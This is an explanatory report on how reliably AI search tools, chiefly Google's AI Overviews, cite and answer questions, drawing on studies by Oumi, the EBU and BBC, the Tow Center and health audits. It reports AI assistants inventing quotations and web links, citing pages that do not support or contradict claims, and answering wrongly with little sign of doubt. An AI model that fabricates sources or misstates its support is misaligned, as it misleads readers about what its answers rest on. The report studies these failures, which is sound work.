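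*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often Google's AI Overviews cite AI-written and human-written pages on what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance. The Overviews cited AI-written pages more often, even when the two kinds ranked equally well. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results, which suggests that ranking filters out AI-written pages more than the citation step does.

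Answer engines may have a weaker pool of sources to choose from because some publishers block AI crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research in which reputable news sites blocked them more often than sites with misinformation did. AI-written pages also make provenance harder to trace, because they may summarise other pages without naming them. A reader who follows a link to such a page may still not reach anyone who knows the subject.

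### Citations found after the answer was written

An answer can cite pages that contributed little to it. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single facts and used a language model to estimate how strongly passages on each cited page implied those facts. In AI Overviews, forum and social media pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited with them, and pages of under 200 words scored 18 points below. Wikipedia scored 5 points above. Taking little from a forum may be right, but citing it suggests that the answer draws on a wider range of voices than it does. Huang and colleagues did not check these scores by hand, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

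An answer engine can produce a citation in two ways. The model may write a sentence from a page in its prompt and cite that page, or it may write the sentence from what it learned in training, and the system then looks for a page containing the same claim and links to it.

Suppose an answer states that vinegar can damage the seals in a coffee machine and cites the manufacturer's manual, which does warn against vinegar. If the model wrote from the manual, the citation shows where the claim came from. If the model had learned the claim from old forum posts and the system found the manual afterwards, a reader who opens the manual will still find support for the claim, even though the claim didn't come from it. If the manufacturer then withdrew the warning, the model could go on repeating it.

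The difference is greatest when pages disagree. A system that writes a sentence and then searches for a page to match it will tend to find one that agrees, even if five others say that vinegar is harmless. The citation is then poor evidence that the claim is widely accepted. If the model had read the page before writing, the evidence could at least have changed the answer.

Writing a sentence first and finding a citation afterwards is not dishonest in itself, and people who know a subject often do it. A system that also deleted sentences it couldn't match to a source would catch some errors. The practice misleads when readers assume the claim came from the linked page. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response, which is compatible with either method.

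In unusual cases, outsiders can tell whether an answer came from training or from retrieved text. When the BBC's Thomas Germain published invented claims about himself, Google and ChatGPT repeated them within a day. The models could not have learned the claims in training, so they must have used retrieved text. The premature boxing result also suggests retrieval, since only the satirical post contained it.

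With ordinary questions, it is much harder to tell where the answer came from, because it is usually both in the training data and on the cited page. Grossman and colleagues found that when a small edit to a query changed an overview's sources, the overview's wording tended to change too (a correlation of 0.62). This is what one would expect if the model writes from its sources, but also if its wording changed first and the system then found different pages to match.

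*Does the Citation Matter?* found that health overviews without citations scored about as well against doctors' criteria as overviews with them. The paper offers several explanations, including that Google may generate the answer first and look for citations afterwards, but its data cannot show which is right. It suggests comparing AI Overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without retrieval. This would show how much retrieval changes the answers overall, but not where any one sentence came from. A more direct test would be to change a fact on a page and see whether the answer changes too, but researchers can do this only with pages they control.

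### When the sources disagree

When sources disagree, a single answer has to resolve the disagreement, report it or leave it out. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers were less varied in content than ranked results for every category of query. The difference remained after they had a model paraphrase a sample of both into the same style.

Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages contradicted one another on 1.4% of them, or about one claim for every five or six overviews. For example, an overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, while one of its sources gave 2023. The count misses every disagreement in which the engine cited only one side. If the engine picks citations because they match the answer, it is likely to leave out the pages that disagree.

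Trending searches about sports and films seldom involve deep disputes, so policy questions are a harder test. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the AI Overviews (33.4%) opened by taking a side, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these answers may have presented the other side further down, where only people who read on would see it. A direct answer is useful when the evidence points one way, but another of the questions, whether immigration laws need reform, depends on values as well as evidence.

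The wording of an answer can also hide doubt. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT answered without search, 1.5% when it searched, and 1% in AI Overviews. They describe this as removing caution while preserving confidence, but words of certainty such as "always" also fell, from 1% to 0.7% and 0.5%. Only comparing GPT with and without search isolates the effect of search, since Google uses a different model. A model that has looked something up may also have good reason to hedge less. To show that cautious pages become confident answers, researchers would have to compare the hedging in each answer with that in its sources.

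Aral and colleagues propose that engines mark contested claims so that readers can see when reputable sources disagree. This looks technically feasible when the conflict is between pages the engine already cites. Xu and colleagues used an automated check to find such conflicts, and human reviewers agreed with the check on all 20 they sampled.

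## Do the cited pages support the answers?

A citation helps a reader only if the page backs up the sentence it accompanies. Researchers check this with two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's checkable statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they accompany. As formulas:

- citation recall = checkable statements with full support ÷ all checkable statements
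- citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an engine answers the question about descaling a coffee machine in five sentences, with six citations:

| Statement | Cited pages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limescale slows the pump and dulls the taste. | Manual (pump only), tips column (taste only) | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| Hard water makes limescale build up faster. | Shop | Yes | 1 of 1 |
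| Vinegar can damage rubber seals. | Manual | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Descaling takes half an hour. | Forum thread (gives no time) | No | 0 of 1 |
| Citric acid is safe for every machine. | Shop (recommends it for some machines) | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. In the first row, the two pages support the whole sentence only together, so both count.

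An engine that attached twenty links to every sentence would probably have high recall, since some of the links would support the sentence, but its precision would be low and the reader might have to open most of them to find one that did. An engine that cited one sentence correctly and left the rest uncited would have perfect precision but poor recall. Researchers sometimes combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 63% here.

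Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The advice to eat rocks would count as supported.

### The first audit

Both measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which Liu, Zhang and Liang tested Bing Chat, Perplexity and two smaller engines, NeevaAI and YouChat, in February and March 2023. Each engine received 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 paid annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

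YouChat lowered the first average with a recall of 11%, while the other three engines scored between 59% and 69%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at almost 90%, but about two in five of its sentences lacked full support.

One answer in the study made the same mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope as Bard and cited a NASA page that did not support the claim. A reader who opened the page could have noticed, but someone who has to ask about Webb's discoveries is unlikely to suspect a mistake.

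The annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, before they saw its citations. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have worse support, and YouChat came first for usefulness and last on both citation measures. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines with good citation scores often copied closely from their sources, which keeps a sentence faithful to the page but can make it less relevant to the question.

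### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The best-known recent figures come from Oumi, the start-up that tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. The newspaper published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald also ran the article, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. It ran the first round in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and the second in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

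*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI built the benchmark. Each question has one short answer that does not change, such as the television station that first showed a certain Canadian reality series. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong, and a second person then had to reach the writer's answer independently.

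Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes what Oumi did with each question. A program ran the search in a browser, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. It also collected the passages that the citations linked to. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, compared the overview with the benchmark's answer. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built to check claims, then judged whether the linked passages supported each sentence. Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all led to a passage it could find. That left 1,609 in the Gemini 3 round, or 37% of the questions:

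| Gemini 3 overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, and the cited passages supported 67% of them. This share is higher than the 39% in the top row for the same overviews because each overview had about three claims on average, and a single unsupported claim kept it out of that row.

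### How accuracy rose while support fell

Only 158 questions produced a usable overview in both rounds, so the comparison of the two models' support rests on those:

| The same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Press reports, including the Miami Herald's, give 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. Each column of Webb's figures adds up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 158 answers. The shares of correct answers alone would be about 42% and 60%.

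Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions because Oumi measured them on different parts of the text. An overview counts as correct if it gets the requested fact right, whatever else it contains, but HallOumi++ checks every claim. Suppose someone asks when a museum opened. The old model gives only the year, which is on a cited page. The new one also gives the right year, but adds the founder's name and the number of visitors, which the cited pages don't mention. Both answers count as correct, but the second is less well supported. The extra claims may also be false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of his death wrong.

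Oumi's data can't show why Gemini 3 did worse on support. Webb suggests that models trained to reason at length may hallucinate more. Gemini 3 may also have learned more facts in training and include them whether or not a cited page contains them. Or it may have taken its extra claims from other parts of the cited pages. Oumi checked only the linked passages, and Webb acknowledges that Oumi couldn't see what text Google had given the model. If the extra claims did come from elsewhere on the pages, the pages would support more of the answer than Oumi's figures suggest, but readers would have to search for the right paragraph.

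The sample is also small, at 158 questions, or under 4% of the benchmark. If the two rounds are treated as separate random samples, the 19-point rise in correct answers with unsupported claims has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably not chance. The 5-point rise in accuracy is about eight questions and has a margin of about 6 points, so it could be chance, and the evidence for better accuracy has to come from the larger samples. The questions were not selected at random, because each needed two overviews with passages that Oumi could locate.

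### Google's objections and Oumi's interest

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson said that SimpleQA contained incorrect information and did not reflect what people search for. Google also told The Deep View, a technology newsletter, that the study "uses one AI to grade another" (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*).

The benchmark contains errors. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3% were faulty, because of problems such as ambiguous wording or disagreement among reputable sources. If the overviews answered those questions reasonably and Oumi's judge marked them wrong, faulty questions would account for up to a third of the 9% error rate.

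Google prefers its own cleaned version, which *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted, and ended with 1,000 questions. Webb replies that the choice hardly matters, because Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. But the scores are similar partly because Google also made the cleaned version harder, which weakens this argument. Haas and colleagues report that resolving conflicts between sources and accepting a range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then discarded questions that all the leading models had solved, to keep the test difficult, and the score fell to 55.6%.

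Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that the complaint that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches is "somewhat valid", but that tests by outsiders are crucial. As The Decoder points out, picking questions that a model had already got wrong raises the failure rate. But the benchmark also leaves out searches that are hard for answer engines. Its questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023, and Wikipedia was a source for about four-fifths of them. The Times describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a headline about it. SimpleQA could not have included that question. The 9% may therefore be too high or too low for ordinary searches.

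Google has not supplied the missing figures. It has published a test in which Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and it says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data for the overviews.

Oumi has a commercial interest too. It sells a platform for building specialised AI models, and Webb's account of the study offers readers free credits for it. Its best-known model checks AI answers, so a finding that they need checking is good advertising. Given this interest, the 91% figure on accuracy is more trustworthy than the 39% figure on support. To measure accuracy, Oumi used another company's model to compare the overviews with answers that OpenAI had fixed in advance, which left Oumi little room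 to influence the result. The support figures depend on HallOumi++, which Oumi had not released to the public when it reported the study.

### Can one AI model check another?

Human annotators can check a few thousand answers at most, so the larger studies use a language model to judge them. Webb defends this as normal practice, including at Google, and says the key is to know how often the model is wrong. Oumi checked its judges by hand on a small sample and found an error rate of no more than about 3% on 25 accurate overviews.

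*Does the Citation Matter?*, the October 2026 study of health overviews, tested the public version of HallOumi and found many more errors. Two people judged 100 statements against the cited pages, and HallOumi's labels matched their judgements on 81. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, the human judge considered the statement supported and HallOumi labelled it unsupported. HallOumi correctly labelled 51 of the 67 supported statements (76%, its sensitivity) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (91%, its specificity).

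These error rates make it possible to correct the result. HallOumi passed 47.1% of the statements in the full study, but it also misses about a quarter of those that deserve to pass. The standard correction is:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 57%. Because the error rates come from only 100 statements, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

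If HallOumi++ were as strict as the public version, the same correction would raise Oumi's 67% to about 86%. This is only an illustration, since Webb describes HallOumi++ as more accurate and Oumi's own check found few errors. But it shows how much a reported figure can depend on the judge.

Other judges are too lenient. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both rated whether citations in answers from 45 research systems gave full, partial or no support. When the assessors worked from scratch, their ratings matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. The assessors found no support in 35% of cases, while GPT-4o found none in only 18%. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's rating first, though some may have deferred to it.

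The human ratings were not a firm standard either. Another person re-judged 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o (0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07), on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both scores are low, which suggests that partial support is hard for anyone to judge. GPT-4o and the original assessors agreed much more on which systems were best overall, so automated judges are more useful for comparing engines than for measuring exactly what share of an engine's claims are supported.

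### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues found far fewer unsupported claims in their sample of overviews. They had Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split each overview into single facts and compare each fact with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11% lacked support:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale through the ticket seller AXS |
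| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a cited page explains that it only loops around it) |
| The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |

The most common unsupported claims are those the cited page doesn't mention, but claims the page contradicts are worse for the reader, who has a link to the correct information and no reason to think it differs from the answer. Citing more credible sites would not solve the problem by itself, because Xu and colleagues found that a site's credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched it.

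The 11% could be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on social media and video sites, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, so some claims that seem unsupported may come from there. If every unsupported claim in an overview citing such a page were on that page, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Cited weather forecasts have also often changed by the time a researcher's program reads them, which is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category passed.

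There are also reasons to think the figure is too low. The program that split up the overviews missed about one fact in six, so those facts went unchecked. Human reviewers checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and confirmed 98, and in the other two Grok had been too generous.

### Why the figures differ

All three of these 2026 studies are about the same Google product:

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | *Does the Citation Matter?* |
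|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Obscure facts | Trending searches | Health questions |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Unit counted | Claim, about 3 per overview | Single fact, about 13 per overview | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text it had to match | Linked passages | Any page the overview cited | Pages cited for that statement |
| Share supported | 67% | 89% | 47% (57% corrected) |

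Trending searches are about events that many websites have just covered, so the engine can easily find a page with the facts. An obscure question may have only one or two good pages. Health questions can be long and complicated, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that support fell as they became more complex. Support also depends on the kind of health question. In the 74 health overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, almost 95% of the claims had support.

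The measured support rate depends on the unit being checked as much as on the question being asked. If a sentence gives a singer's birthplace, age, first album and record label, and the cited pages contain everything except the label, support is 0% when the sentence counts as one claim and 75% when it counts as four facts. Oumi's overviews average about three claims each, and Webb describes HallOumi++ as checking sentences, so the claims probably often contain several facts.

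The studies also differ in what text they count as evidence. Xu and colleagues pass a claim if any page the overview cites supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads elsewhere. This is more lenient than Liu and colleagues' definition of citation recall. Oumi was stricter because it checked only the linked passages. The studies treat unreadable pages differently. Oumi discarded overviews whose passages it couldn't find. Xu and colleagues didn't read social media pages, so claims that relied on them failed. *Does the Citation Matter?* set aside statements whose support might have been on a page that couldn't be opened.

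Xu and colleagues found full support for every claim in 41.9% of overviews, and Oumi found that 39% were both fully supported and correct. These results are closer than the studies' figures of 67% and 89% suggest. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because longer answers have more chances to fail. Still, a typical overview in either sample contained at least one claim that the researchers could not find in its sources.

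This evidence doesn't show how much citations have improved since 2023. The three later studies used different questions, judges and units than Liu and colleagues did, and none reports citation precision.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The Times reported that Google's overviews give "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The calculation starts from Google's figure of more than five trillion searches a year, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) dates to January 2025. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

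That result assumes that every search shows an overview, which is not the case. Li and Aral found overviews on 42% of searches from the United States in 2024. A more recent experiment, Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), recorded 68,089 searches by people in the United States, and about 41% of them triggered an overview, according to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which implies overviews on half of all searches. Xu and colleagues saw them on only 13.7% of trending searches, many of which were just a name or a sports fixture.

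| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% (implied by the 51 million) | 51 million |
| 50% (implied by Chandler) | 26 million |
| 42% (Li and Aral) | 22 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

The estimate of "tens of millions" still holds if overviews appear on 42% of searches, but it also assumes, without good reason, that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. A question about the capital of France is much less likely to get a wrong answer than one about an obscure award, and a question about this morning's news may be riskier than either. If only 1% of ordinary overviews were wrong, the total at the same display rate would be 2.4 million an hour. A proper estimate would require people to check the answers in a random sample of real searches that produced an overview, and only Google has the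 search records to draw that sample from.

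## How reliable are the answers on news and health?

SimpleQA, the benchmark Oumi used, consists of questions whose answers do not change. News and health are harder to test because the answer to a news question can change within a day, and the right answer to a health question often depends on who is asking. Researchers have therefore tested the two subjects separately, mostly using the judgement of journalists and doctors as the standard.

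### Tracing a quotation to its article

In March 2025, the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek Search, and two versions of Grok, the chatbot from xAI. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

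People who look up the news usually want to know what happened, and few start with a paragraph whose source they need to find. The task also favours traditional search, because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The 60% is therefore evidence of whether these tools can trace a text to its source and indicate when they can't, but a poor estimate of how often they get the news wrong.

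DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Grok 3 sometimes identified the right article but invented a URL for it, which counted as partly incorrect, so invented links probably explain some of its 94% error rate.

ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. Copilot, unlike the other tools, declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Declining would often have been right, since some publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites. The Tow Center ran each query only once and warns that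 a second run would probably produce different answers.

Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to its request for comment, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions about the use of their pages.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC using questions that audiences had really asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They collected the answers in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant that the assistant had added to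 a broadcaster's reporting. They found a significant problem of at least one kind in 45% of the answers:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), states in its headline that the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. This goes further than the data, because an answer could have a significant problem if it gave no sources, or if the cited page lacked a claim that was nevertheless true. The figure closest to an error rate is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, which varied only from 18% to 22% between assistants. Gemini's sourcing problems also raised the 45% figure considerably. The rate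 for the other three assistants together is about 34%.

The design of the study may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Every question came with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would add. An assistant that follows this instruction may cite the broadcaster even when the broadcaster has nothing suitable. When asked about Elon Musk, for example, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The raters also worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they may have been stricter than outsiders.

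Changing stories caused the most problems. Excluding sourcing errors, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. In answers to a broadcaster in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on an article from 2006. A search engine that retrieves pages can still give outdated answers if its model doesn't take the pages' dates into account.

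The assistants also misquoted people. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that appear in none of its sources. It also reworded a quotation from the head of the Unite union, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including both the core questions and the extra ones that broadcasters added about their own countries.

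### Has the news improved since?

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU study could compare the two rounds, but only on BBC questions. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so better subscriptions can't explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came from areas other than accuracy. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance because the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237.

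The EBU's 2025 figures are weak evidence about current models, because they describe models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced. When the EBU published the study, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of their news, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

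Two newer projects found more mixed results, though neither repeats the EBU's method. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current. Others gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead people about their rights or benefits.

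NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, so results for chatbots may not apply to AI Overviews, which neither the Tow Center nor the EBU tested.

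### Health answers against doctors' criteria

*Does the Citation Matter?* did test AI Overviews, and it measured their accuracy separately from how well their citations supported them. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, each with marking criteria written by doctors. The researchers sent 3,611 of these questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and received an overview for 96.4% of them. Google had withdrawn some overviews after the Guardian's reports in January, but they were clearly still common for health questions.

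The overviews passed over more than half of the top five ranked results. Compared with the ranked results, they also relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on some hospitals and public health services. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, supplied 8.0% of the ranked results but 4.7% of the overview citations. The cited pages scored lower on four of six quality measures, including whether a page discloses conflicts of interest. These differences were statistically clear but small.

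The researchers sorted the 24,060 statements in the overviews by whether a reader could check them:

| Kind of statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Cited, and possible to check | 50.6% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |
| Undecided, because a cited page could not be read | 10.9% |

The corrected support rate of 56.7% covers only the statements in the first row. It leaves out the factual claims with no citation at all, which citation recall counts as failures. Including them gives:

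(12,175 checkable statements × 0.567) ÷ (12,175 checkable + 4,996 uncited) = 40%

By this measure, about two in five factual statements in these overviews were supported. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

The doctors' criteria test whether the advice is good. Each is worth up to ten points, and those that describe something harmful carry negative points. Suppose someone asks what to do after missing a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. An answer might earn 8 points for telling them to contact their clinic, 7 for explaining when to take the missed dose and 5 for listing signs of bleeding, and lose 8 for recommending a double dose. (The double-dose criterion is a real one from HealthBench.) An answer that covers the first two points but leaves out bleeding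 scores 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it also recommends a double dose, it scores 7 out of 20, or 35%.

GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, applied 41,180 of these criteria to the overviews:

| Measure | Overviews assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of available points |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of available points |
| Contained a specific error that doctors had named | 2,065 | 22.2% of overviews |
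| Referred an emergency with due urgency | 413 | 94.9% of overviews |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%, so the accuracy score of 54.2% does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. The completeness score is harsh for a similar reason, because OpenAI designed HealthBench for chatbots, which can write at length, whereas the overviews averaged 283 words. A short summary cannot cover everything a doctor would mention, but it can still do harm if it leaves out a warning sign.

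The 22.2% is more worrying because it covers things the overviews actually stated. In one example, the answer recommends checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 458 overviews, or 13% of those graded, contained an error that doctors had named in advance. The true share with a harmful error could be higher, since the doctors had named no specific error for the remaining questions.

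A general check for false information would have missed many of these cases. HealthBench includes such a check for some questions, and 93.4% of the overviews passed it. Of those that passed, 28% still contained a specific claim that the doctors had warned against. The errors were most common on questions where an oversimplified answer could leave out something crucial, at 35.4%, compared with 27.5% on questions where the evidence is uncertain.

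The overviews did best on emergencies. They still failed to refer about 21 of the 413 cases urgently enough, and any such failure could be fatal.

### Supported answers were no more accurate

The most important result is that overviews that kept to their sources did not give noticeably better advice. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the figure was the same for accuracy alone. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

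*Does the Citation Matter?* offers three possible reasons. The cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so a faithful summary repeats their faults. The model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, so the retrieved pages have little effect on the advice. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. All three could be true at once, and the data can't distinguish between them.

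The study's measurements may also have hidden a relationship. Overviews lost most of their points for omissions, and an overview can leave out an essential warning even when a cited page supports every sentence in it. Each overview's support score was also imprecise, because it was based on about four checkable statements on average and on an AI judge that often disagreed with people. Such errors push a correlation towards zero. The correlation was slightly higher among the shorter questions, but still very weak at 0.06.

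The comparison with uncited overviews has a different weakness. Google left out citations most often for high-risk questions, which include emergencies, and overviews scored better on emergencies than on any other type of question. Those higher scores may have offset some of the harm from missing citations. A fair comparison would use the same questions, answered with and without citations.

Even so, the result weakens Google's reply to the Guardian that good websites supported many of the statements in its health overviews. In this study, the better-supported overviews did not give noticeably better advice. Checking a citation can show readers that a claim is unsupported, but it can't show them that the advice is complete or right for them.

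### How far the health figures can be trusted

The questions were longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, and the researchers had made many of them by joining several turns of a conversation into one query. They therefore repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. Length does not seem to explain the main results, because the combined score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, from 39.3% to 39.6%, and uncorrected support rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. The share of overviews without any citations fell from 9.4% to 5.8%, so the long questions had inflated that figure.

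The AI grader is a bigger source of uncertainty. In a sample of graded answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another. But that check covered only the 34 criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. Doctors wrote about 85% of the criteria in the study for individual conversations, and nobody checked the AI's grades on those. The overviews met 91% of the shared criteria for accuracy and completeness but only 43% of the specific ones, so the low scores depend mostly on grades that no doctor has checked.

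All the overviews also came from three days of searches in English from the United States, and Google changes the system often. The study shows that the overviews fell well short of what doctors wanted. But the researchers didn't grade the ranked pages against the doctors' criteria, so the study can't show whether the overviews left people worse informed than a list of links would have.

### Baby care and pregnancy

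*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared overviews with the featured snippets that sometimes appear on the same page. In April 2025, the researchers searched Google for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, most of them from a public record of real Bing searches. An overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a snippet for about a third. Both appeared in 322 cases.

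People who compared the two would often have found a mismatch:

| How the overview and the snippet differed | Share of the 322 pairs |
|---|---|
| Opposite answers, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or durations | 18.7% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or degrees of risk | 11.8% |
| Any of these | 32.3% |

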